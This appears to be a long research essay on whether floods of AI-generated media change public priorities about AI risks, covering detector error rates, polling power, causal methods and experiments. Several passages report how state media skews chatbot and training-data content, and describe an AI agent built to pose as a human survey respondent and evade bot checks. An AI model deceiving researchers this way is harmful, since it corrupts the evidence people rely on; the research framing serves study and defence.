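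Data voids don't fully explain why AI assistants cite sources tied to hostile states. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian, and most often on well-documented subjects. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest came from open Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise before the election, so the assistants' usual way of choosing sources explains the pattern better than a coordinated campaign does. Established outlets with a large stock of material in one language seem to have had far more influence on the answers than the Pravda network, a covert network built for volume.

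Training data is also a reason to take established institutions more seriously than anonymous websites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a widely used open dataset shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. They then trained a small open model, Llama 2 13b, further on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

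In the experiment, a modest amount of text changed a model's answers. But the model had seen relatively little Chinese text beforehand, so each new article may have had a larger effect than it would in a large commercial system. Waight and colleagues also think the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional. The Chinese state wrote for its own citizens, and other websites copied the text. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

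That copying makes the link hard to break. The developers of TildeOpen excluded the Pravda network from their training data, but a list of banned sites cannot catch the same claims on other sites. In *SWARM* (2026), a collection of 2,183 search results in nine languages, a blocklist missed most pages supporting Russian propaganda narratives because such pages also appear on mainstream sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in X's Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts.

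All of these studies tested whether models repeat particular claims or favour a government, not which risks they present as most important. A direct test would ask chatbots which AI risks the government should deal with first, and compare the answers before and after a flood. AI risk in general has plenty of reliable coverage, so a flood would probably have more effect on narrow questions, such as whether a planned data centre will raise bills in a small town. People who ask a chatbot about AI risks already have AI in mind, so the answer is more likely to affect which risk they worry about than whether they rank AI above the cost of living.

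## How can researchers tell whether a flood changed public priorities?

To show that a flood changed public priorities, researchers need to know how much content it added, how many people saw that content, and whether an issue became more important to them. They also need to show that the flood caused the change. A mistake in any of these steps can lead researchers to conclude that a failed flood worked or that a successful one failed.

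### Counting AI-generated content

Programs that detect AI-written text miss some of it and wrongly flag some human-written articles. Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when AI-written articles are rare, because there are many more human-written articles to flag by mistake.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written articles and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If AI wrote 500 of 10,000 articles (5%), the detector flags 450 of them and 95 of the 9,500 human articles, so 83% of its flags are right. If AI wrote only 50 (0.5%), it flags 45 of them and about 100 human articles, so only 31% of its flags are right. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives a similar example, in which one detector's flags are right 16% of the time when 1% of essays are AI-written and 95% of the time when half are. Flags are therefore least reliable at the start of a flood, when an early warning would be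 most useful.

AI-text detectors often have higher false alarm rates on real websites than in tests. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set a detector to flag 1% of the human-written text in a standard test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when very little text online was AI-written, so almost every flag was a mistake. The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones.

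| Share of articles that are AI-written | Flags that are right if false alarms are 1% | Flags that are right if false alarms are 4.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 31% | 9% |
| 5% | 83% | 51% |
| 24% | 97% | 86% |

The last row matches the estimate by Visokay and colleagues that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. At that level, most flagged pages do contain such text, even with a mediocre detector.

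Better detectors reduce the problem. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. If it also caught 90% of AI-written articles, about 98% of its flags would be right even when only 0.5% of articles were AI-written. However, its developer charges by the word, so running it on millions of pages is expensive. It also caught only 71% of the AI-written texts in a test on languages other than English.

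The measured size of a flood also depends on what counts as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors rarely gave an "AI" label to essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. But when the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results, its false alarms rose about tenfold. Many articles in a flood could get a "mixed" label, since people may edit AI drafts before publishing them.

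Some detection errors are unavoidable when human and AI writing overlap. Schnell expresses this limit using total variation (TV), which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, from 0 to 1. If half of all texts are AI-written, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV compares human and AI writing. With a TV of 0.9, even the best possible detector would be wrong about 5% of the time. Longer texts can reduce errors by giving the detector more evidence.

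Human writing can also be hardest to distinguish from AI text when the writer is not a native speaker. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 12%. Those detectors are now old, but the result suggests that a detector might mistake a small foreign news site for part of a flood, and that a flood's operator might evade detection by asking a model to revise the text.

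Researchers who only want to know how large a flood is don't need to judge each article correctly. They can estimate the share of AI-written articles from the share of flagged ones:

share of AI-written articles = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If a detector flags 5.45% of articles about AI, catches 90% of the AI-generated ones and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones, then about 5% of the articles are AI-generated. If it wrongly flags 4.5% of the human-written ones instead, the estimate falls to 1.1%. An error of 3.5 percentage points in the false-alarm rate therefore changes the estimated size of the flood by a factor of about 4.5. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page and two detectors that work in different ways.

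Looking at whole websites also helps, because 60 flagged articles out of 100 are much stronger evidence than one flagged article. But false alarms cluster on particular sites, probably because the detector reacts to a site's page template. Researchers should check a site's pages from before 2022, if it has any, before calling it an AI content farm.

Detectors cannot show whether anyone planned a flood. To find coordination, researchers usually look for accounts that post the same links or wording within seconds of one another, share images, or were created at about the same time. AI makes the search for matching text less effective, since a model can word every post differently, but timing and shared links are harder to disguise. Coordination doesn't prove deception. Members of a trade union may all post about AI and jobs on the same morning because their union asked them to, and a flood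 that nobody planned would show no coordination.

An article's subject affects public priorities more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. Researchers should therefore count all the articles about each AI risk, both human and AI-written, and then estimate how many the flood added.

### Counting the people who saw it

AI-generated text is most common on the websites people are least likely to visit. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages on the lowest-scoring sites contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 11.6% on the highest-scoring ones. Across all the years in the study, the highest-scoring sites had 4% of pages but 30% of total PageRank, which approximates where someone following links at random would end up. AI text would therefore make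 up a smaller share of what that person read than of what websites published. But links are a poor guide to what people see in social media feeds or chatbot answers.

Researchers could instead ask people what they have seen, but their answers are unreliable. Bartels (1993) warns in *Messages Received* that these reports can be biased in ways that create artificial correlations with political opinions. For example, someone who already worries about AI may remember more stories about it, so exposure would seem to cause worry even if the stories had no effect.

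Browsing panels don't rely on people remembering what they saw. Volunteers install software that records the pages they visit, and researchers check those pages against a list of the flood's websites. However, people who agree to this may differ from those who refuse, and software on a computer misses what people see in phone apps. Panels are also too small to study a flood with little reach. If one adult in 1,000 sees a flood's content in a month, a panel of 2,000 will include about two people who saw it.

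Platforms hold the best exposure data, but outsiders can see little of it. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Even CrowdTangle showed mainly reactions, comments and shares, not how many people had seen a post. X ended free access to its data in 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers data for studying certain risks, but having to get approval first makes it harder to study a flood that lasts a week.

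Even when view counts are public, they don't show how many different people saw a post, how long they looked, or whether the viewers were human. A million total views could be a million people seeing one post each or 10,000 people seeing 100 posts each. The two cases could affect priorities very differently if repetition matters as much as the hashtag experiment suggests.

### Measuring importance

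The open question about the country's most important problem is the strictest test of salience, but it is a poor tool for detecting small changes in a rare answer. The number of people that a pollster must interview in each wave, before and after a flood, is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares giving the answer before and after. The number 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a change when there was none to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

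For a rise from 0.5% to 1%, the bracket comes to 0.0149 and the squared difference to 0.000025, so *n* is about 4,700 people per wave. Real polls need more people because pollsters weight answers to match the population, which makes the results less precise. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), the July poll that included the open question, had 1,200 respondents and a margin of error of four points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.8 points, so weighting roughly doubled the sample needed for a given precision. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With a design effect of 2, detecting the rise would take about 9,300 people per wave, or nearly eight of Gallup's monthly polls. With one such poll before a flood and one after it, AI's share would have to rise from 0.5% to about 2.4% for an 80% chance of detection.

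| Question | Change to detect | People per wave | With a design effect of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most important problem, in people's own words | 0.5% to 1% name AI | 4,700 | 9,300 |
| Issues that matter most to one's vote, from a list | 35% to 40% choose AI | 1,500 | 2,900 |
| Which of six AI risks the government should tackle first | 17% to 22% choose one risk | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The question about AI risks needs the fewest people and measures a flood's most likely effect, a change in which aspect of AI comes to mind. Interviewing the same people twice reduces the number needed further, because it removes differences between the two samples. If people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.6, the pollster would need about 60% fewer people. But the first interview may itself make people think about AI.

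How a pollster sorts answers to open-ended questions can matter as much as the sample size. Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) used an AI tool to group the answers of 2,000 registered voters in April. The economy led with 29%, while Iran had 12%, foreign policy 10% and war 3%. The last three could reasonably count as one issue with 25% or as three minor ones. Answers about AI could split in the same way between jobs, electricity prices and technology. Researchers should therefore fix their categories before a flood starts and use the same rules to sort the answers collected before and after it.

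Search data are available sooner than polls and cost less. Google Trends shows how often people search for a term relative to its peak in a given place and period. It could reveal a sudden interest in data centres within hours. But people search for things they are curious about as well as things they think important, and automated searches could inflate the numbers. A rise in searches is better evidence that a flood got attention than that it changed priorities.

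### Fake respondents

A campaign could also fake survey answers instead of changing people's priorities. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys while posing as a person with a given age, income, education and party. The agent remembers its earlier answers, makes spelling mistakes to match its supposed education, and types at human speed. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. It also gave varied, plausible answers when asked to name the country's most important problem.

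The agent named China as America's main military rival 86% of the time, but only 12% of the time when one added sentence told it never to answer in a way that was negative towards China. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 respondents like this agent could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign.

A rare answer is even easier to fake. In an online poll of 1,500 people, 0.5% is seven or eight people, so eight fake respondents who named AI would double its share. A researcher might then conclude that a flood had changed the public's priorities when they had not changed. Westwood says that telephone polls that dial random numbers, such as Gallup's, and surveys that recruit people by postal address are probably immune, because an attacker can't volunteer for them.

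Whether this is happening is disputed. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than remaining in a survey company's panel, where each member's devices, history and behaviour are tracked over time. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the agent's code, which prevents others from checking the result. One of these researchers works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

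A study funded by Prolific found little sign of AI agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests older bots more than modern AI. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers test its detection tool.

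The base-rate problem applies here too. Prolific's tool made no mistakes on 124 surveys completed by humans, but a tool with a 2.4% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on that many. All of the flags at the 12 companies could therefore be false alarms. The study is reassuring about agents like the ones Prolific tested, but less so about agents designed to evade its tool.

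Real people who consult chatbots are probably a more common problem. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* reports that language model use approaches one third in writing-heavy online tasks. If respondents ask a chatbot what the country's most important problem is, the poll partly measures the chatbot's answers.

### Why real events make cause hard to prove

Even with perfect measurements of a flood, its audience and the public's priorities, researchers would still have to rule out other causes. The cyberattacks and computer failures of autumn 2026 show how hard that is. If someone had begun flooding social media in October with posts about AI-assisted hacking, public concern about it would probably have risen afterwards. But in the same weeks journalists were covering real failures, people were living through them, and pollsters had started asking about them,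 so comparing October with November could not have shown how much of the public's worry came from any one source.

The attacks could even have caused the flood. People who publish AI-generated content for advertising money choose subjects that already attract attention, so the videos about hackers could be a response to public concern instead of its cause.

Time-lag tests can show that coverage rose before concern, but not that coverage caused the concern. If hackers shut down a bank's systems on Monday, articles might appear on Tuesday and customers might start to worry on Friday, when their wages fail to arrive. Coverage would come three days before concern even if nobody had read the articles.

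Vector autoregression goes further by modelling several series together, each as a function of the recent past of all of them. A simple version for a flood has two equations:

*S*ₜ = *a* + *bS*ₜ₋₁ + *cF*ₜ₋₁ + *dE*ₜ + error

*F*ₜ = *g* + *hF*ₜ₋₁ + *kS*ₜ₋₁ + *mE*ₜ + error

Here *S* is the salience of an issue, *F* is the number of views the flood received, *E* measures real events, and *t* is the day or week. If *c* is above zero, the flood predicts later salience after allowing for past salience and events. If *k* is above zero, the flood's producers are following the public.

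The result is only as reliable as *E*. In the study of how national outlets follow leading ones, Yousuf adjusted both series for the weekly number of recorded events before comparing them, so that two outlets reacting to the same war would not seem to be copying each other. But a count gives a minor incident the same weight as a national emergency. The polls also have to be frequent enough, because a monthly poll can miss a short spike of attention.

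Natural experiments use accidents or outside decisions that expose some people to content and not others. King's 2019 talk *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* gives examples, including new television towers whose signals were blocked by hills in some places and the arrival of Fox News in some towns before others. For a flood, the equivalent might be a platform removing a network of accounts in one country before another. X's change to its ranking weights in August 2026 could also help, if it increased the reach of AI-made pictures on X but not on other platforms.

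Researchers can then compare changes in the two groups. Suppose the share of people who call AI-assisted hacking the most urgent AI risk rises from 12% to 20% in a country where the flood continued and from 11% to 17% in one where the platform removed it. If researchers looked only at the first country, they would attribute an eight-point rise to the flood. Subtracting the second country's six-point rise leaves two points. This method assumes that concern would otherwise have risen equally in both countries, which fails if hackers attacked one of them more heavily. It also misses any effect that spread from one country to the other through international news.

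### Experiments that changed the news

Random assignment keeps the effects of real events from being mistaken for the effects of media, because real events affect all the groups alike. In the classic agenda-setting experiments, described in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982), Iyengar, Peters and Kinder secretly edited recordings of the evening news, inserting old stories about one national problem and removing other stories. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, each received $20 to watch the broadcasts at Yale University on four consecutive days. They rated the importance of several problems the day before the first broadcast and the day after the last.

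In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in America's defences, 18 minutes in total, and 15 saw no defence stories. Defence rose from sixth to second among eight problems in the first group and hardly moved in the second. In the second experiment, three groups of 14 or 15 people saw 15 to 21 minutes of stories about either defence, pollution or inflation. Pollution rose from fifth to second in the group that saw pollution stories, and defence rose from sixth to fourth in the group that saw defence stories.

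The inflation stories had no detectable effect. Iyengar and colleagues thought this was because participants had already rated inflation's importance at 18.5 out of 20, which left little room for a rise. The same problem could affect questions that ask how worried people are about AI, since many are already very worried, but not questions that ask them to choose between AI and other issues.

In the experiments, people who thought of more arguments against the stories changed their priorities less, and people who knew more about politics thought of more such arguments. How much people remembered of the stories made no clear difference. If the same holds for AI, a flood might most affect the priorities of people who have thought least about AI.

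These results are strong for such small groups, but the way the groups were used is also a weakness. The researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, not individuals, so something unusual about a single session could have affected the results. Bartels also notes that laboratory experiments avoid many of the problems of surveys but may not reflect ordinary life. The participants had come to Yale to watch the news, whereas most people scroll past most of a flood. The experiments therefore support the step from exposure to salience, but not the steps that must come before it.

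King, Schneer and White (2017), the paper on which that talk was based, tested a longer part of the chain with real news outlets. After nearly five years of negotiation, the researchers persuaded 48 mostly small outlets to take part, 33 of them in the main experiments. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for publication. The journalists kept control of what they wrote and avoided breaking news so that the articles would suit either week.

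Across 35 such experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, an average of about three extra articles led to 13,166 additional Twitter posts about the policy area over the following week. That was 62.7% of a normal day's posts, or 10.4% of a normal week's. On the first day, about 3,300 more people posted about the area than otherwise would have. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans and had faded by the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles.

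This experiment is much closer to real life than the Yale experiments, and it shows that a few articles can get many people talking. But the researchers measured what people posted, not what they thought most important. Someone may post about a story on water pollution and still vote based on prices. The outlets also had regular readers and promoted their articles as usual, which an anonymous AI-run website could not easily match. The experiment is stronger evidence for the influence of news pickup than for the influence of volume.

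Researchers could instead use language models to simulate the public, at almost no cost or risk. In one study that Yousuf cites, though, simulated people reproduced the direction of human agenda-setting effects but not their size. Size is the main question for a flood, since a real effect could still be too small to matter.

### A study that could test a flood

The most direct ethical test would be an experiment on the feeds of people who had agreed to take part. Researchers would recruit adults by postal address, which keeps out fake respondents, and ask them to install software that can add posts to their social media feeds. They would then randomly assign each person to one of four groups for four weeks:

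- an ordinary feed
- a feed with added AI-generated posts about data centres' electricity use
- a feed with added AI-generated posts about loss of human control over AI
- a feed with added AI-generated posts about cooking

Added posts push other content down the feed, so without the cooking group, researchers could not tell whether a change came from the subject of the posts or from the loss of the content they displaced. All the added posts should be accurate, similar in length and style, and a realistic share of the feed, such as one post in 50. A second version with one post in ten would test whether more posts have a larger effect.

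Participants would answer the same questions before the experiment, the day after it ended and a month later. The open question about the country's most important problem should come first, so that later questions about AI can't influence the answer. The question of which AI risk the government should tackle first would come next. Assuming a design effect of 2, detecting a rise from 17% to 22% would take about 2,000 people per group. If a fifth dropped out, the researchers would need to recruit 2,500 per group, or 10,000 in all. A cyberattack during the experiment would affect every group, so it would not bias the comparison, though it could make the posts about AI more or less effective. Repeating the experiment a few months later would help show whether that had happened.

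Researchers would then need to combine the result with data on how many people a real flood reached. Suppose four weeks of added posts raised the share choosing electricity use by five percentage points, but a real flood reached only 2% of adults. If nobody else was affected, the national share would rise by 0.1 points. Detecting a rise from 17% to 17.1% would take more than two million people per wave, so an ordinary poll could not find the effect, however well its questions were chosen.

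An experiment on feeds cannot show whether a flood would spread unaided or get into the news. To study how stories get into the news, researchers could update Whitney and Becker's 1982 experiment by giving consenting editors a file of possible stories and randomly varying how many of the AI-generated ones concern each risk. That would test whether the number of stories about a risk still influences what editors choose when the stories don't come from a trusted news agency.

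It would be wrong to test the whole chain by releasing a flood on the public, even if every post were true, because people could not consent and the experiment might change which policies a government pursued. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich drew heavy criticism for secretly posting AI-written comments in a Reddit forum to see whether the comments changed users' minds. Even the experiment by King and colleagues, which used ordinary journalism from willing outlets, altered a national discussion whose participants did not know about the experiment.

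Asking for consent can bias the results, because people who know that a study is about AI may give the subject more attention. Researchers could describe the experiment as a study of social media feeds and explain its full purpose afterwards. The Yale team similarly described its experiment as a study of how people judge news programmes. Researchers should also avoid the weeks before an election and let people leave at any time.

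When researchers cannot ethically test a step by experiment, they will have to study it in floods that other people start. Browsing panels, archives of posts and regular polls with fixed questions must already be running when a flood begins, because nobody can go back and measure what public priorities were before it.

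## Does attention to one AI risk take attention from another?

Attention to one AI risk probably takes some attention from others, but it does not seem to make people worry about them much less. A campaign to draw attention away from a risk could therefore succeed by keeping it out of the news and off lawmakers' agendas, even if the public stayed worried.

### Limited space for issues

Hilgartner and Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). In their model, newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems they can handle at once. Problems compete for a place and must remain dramatic to keep it. Individuals attend first to what affects them directly and may have little "surplus compassion" left for anything else.

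Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, drew the strict conclusion that agenda-setting is zero-sum, so one issue can rise only if another falls. An American network's evening news had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. New channels could add hours of news, but they could not add hours to the audience's day. Zhu wrote the competition as an equation, shown here for two issues:

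Δ*P* = *bMQ* − *cNP*

*P* is the share of people who name an issue as the most important problem, and *Q* is the share who name its competitor. *M* and *N* are the numbers of recent stories about the issue and the competitor, and *b* and *c* measure how easily coverage changes people's priorities. The first product represents people who switch to the issue because of its coverage, and the second represents people who switch to the competitor.

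If *b* and *c* are equal and everyone names one of the two issues, *P* settles at *M* / (*M* + *N*), the issue's share of coverage. If news outlets run ten stories a week on AI's electricity use and ten on loss of control, half the public ends up naming each issue. If a flood leads them to run 30 on electricity use, the share naming loss of control gradually falls to a quarter, even though it still gets ten stories a week.

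Zhu tested the theory on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession, using 48 weeks of front pages and network news from June 1990 to April 1991. Deficit news drew public attention away from the conflict around the government shutdown of October 1990, and news of the conflict drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait. But coverage of either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the effect on the economy. Zhu had only 16 polls and estimated public opinion for the weeks between them, and the three issues made up only about 40% of the public's answers.

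A preliminary analysis also suggested that competition came mainly from people's concern about other issues, not from past coverage of them. If so, a flood of media about an issue nobody cares about would displace very little concern about other issues.

In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) analysed Gallup's most-important-problem polls from 1958 to 2020 and found the public agenda "essentially competitive", with no change in the balance over time. Issues involving material needs were more likely to compete, while those involving values such as self-expression were more likely to rise together. The poll question favours competition because people may name only one or two problems. However, Zhu noted that even when pollsters let people name as many issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

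### Less attention, but not less worry

A similar idea about emotion, the "finite pool of worry", holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about one threat falls as concern about another grows. The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of this idea because a new threat suddenly dominated the news everywhere.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. An early version of the study found that tweets and news articles about terrorism also declined, while those about the economy and unemployment increased. Economic problems gained attention from a crisis that plainly affected them, as the recession did in Zhu's study.

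British data gave a similar result. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, interviewed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. Their view of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures, and it fell by only 0.10 on the fourth, on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" more than halved, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic's first wave to 0.064% in the following months.

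*COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) also used British panel data, but reached the conclusion in its title. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed. In experiments that the University of Colorado Boulder publicised, briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing.

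Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. AI risks have had much less time to become one, so worry about them may depend more on continuing coverage. Nobody has yet run a comparable test on AI.

### The dispute over extinction and present harms

Since 2023, critics have argued that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. A *Nature* editorial that year urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords also judged apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

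Others fear that the critics will draw attention away from the larger danger. *Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. On this view, extinction belongs in the discussion even if it is improbable. Both sides assume that attention is limited, but they disagree about which risk deserves it.

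*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues for a third position, that the two concerns support each other. Google searches provide a little evidence for this. In August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death, searches for "AI extinction" rose alongside a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide". Someone who reads about one harm from AI may go on to look up another.

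### Experiments with headlines about extinction

The most direct test of the distraction claim is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing style. Participants then rated statements about what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

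The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted P is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value under 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
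| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased it. The only result suggesting distraction was a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

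The larger third study did not replicate that fall. Its estimate was +0.11, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as the second study suggested. People in all groups thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence that reading a few stories about extinction does not make individuals care much less about present harms. In the University of Zurich (2025) announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but do not settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

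### A test of 18 messages

With a different method, extinction seems to compete poorly with other AI risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

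Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, which did consistently well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and were worst or second worst in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers belong to organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, and they argue that campaigners should start with everyday harms. They also tested only three messages per theme. One mental-health message about an AI therapist did so badly that it lowered the score for its whole theme, and a better-written message about extinction might have scored higher. In focus groups, people who cared about jobs rarely connected their own risk of losing work to political action, so a compelling message may not lead people to act politically.

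The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether reading about one risk made them care less about another. The Quinnipiac University poll, in which most Americans were concerned about human survival, suggests that a theme can rank last and still worry people.

### Why rankings can show displacement that ratings miss

Suppose a woman rates her concern about job loss at 8 out of 10, harm to children at 7 and loss of control at 6. After a month of stories about loss of control, she rates it at 9 and leaves the other two unchanged. Her ratings show no distraction from the other risks. But if a pollster asks her which risk the government should tackle first, her answer has changed from job loss to loss of control.

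A ranking shows that the order of a respondent's concerns has changed, but not why. If she newly ranks loss of control first, her concern about it may have risen, or it may have stayed at 6 while her concern about the other risks fell to 5. Researchers need ratings to tell these cases apart and a ranking to see which risk comes first. The ranking is also the more direct measure of salience.

Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in their first two experiments but based their conclusion about distraction on separate ratings. Their evidence is therefore stronger on whether extinction stories reduce worry about present harms than on whether they change which risk people put first.

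Experts' answers also depend on how the question is asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 AI experts to choose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. The two rankings are not strictly comparable, because experts rated severity only for risks they specialised in but chose their top three from all 24.

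### Crowding out in newsrooms and legislatures

Participants in a survey experiment read its headlines in addition to their usual news, so the extinction group did not lose any stories about job loss. Editors have limited room and must drop some stories to run others. Suppose a news programme has room for five AI stories a week and usually gives two to job loss, two to risks to children and one to loss of control. If a flood of AI-generated media leads the editor to run three stories on electricity use, only two places remain for the other three risks. Viewers might then see less about job loss for months, which is very different from reading five extra headlines once.

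Legislatures can handle even fewer issues at once. Zhu described agenda-setting as a filter whose capacity shrinks at each stage from interest groups to policy, and noted that politicians often prefer to deal with one problem at a time. A committee that spends four of its ten hearing days on extinction risk has six left for everything else, however worried voters are about bias. It could postpone a bill on bias without any change in public opinion, so an opinion survey would miss the effect.

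Some evidence suggests that warnings about extinction reached the policy agenda. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and the idea of a threat to humanity. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, most discussions of risk concerned misuse, sudden advances and loss of control. But President Biden's executive order on AI, signed days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Neither case shows what officials would have done without the warnings. Finding out would require records of what editors and committees dropped, and the causal methods used to study media floods in general.

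### Burying a risk or promoting one

Drawing attention to a risk generally takes fewer views than reducing attention to one. In the earlier example of four AI risks on a platform, doubling one risk's share of views took 500,000 extra views, while halving a rival's share, from 25% to 12.5%, would take a million views about something else. The gap is much wider for an obscure risk with a 5% share, which takes about 56,000 extra views to double but still a million to halve.

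The experiments also support this. Reading five headlines raised people's sense of what AI could do to humanity, and someone promoting a risk doesn't need people to care less about other risks. Someone trying to bury a risk has to overcome existing worry, which lasted even through the pandemic in most of the climate studies. A flood of media could probably at most make people hear less about the risk while they stayed worried about it. That might be enough, because officials face little pressure over a risk that people rarely mention to pollsters or representatives.

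Someone who tried to distract people from loss of control with stories about chatbots harming children might draw more attention to AI's dangers generally, as the search data suggest. In Zhu's study, news about the war and the deficit similarly increased attention to the recession. A flood of stories about something unrelated to AI would be less likely to backfire, and some governments have tried to distract people from other subjects this way.

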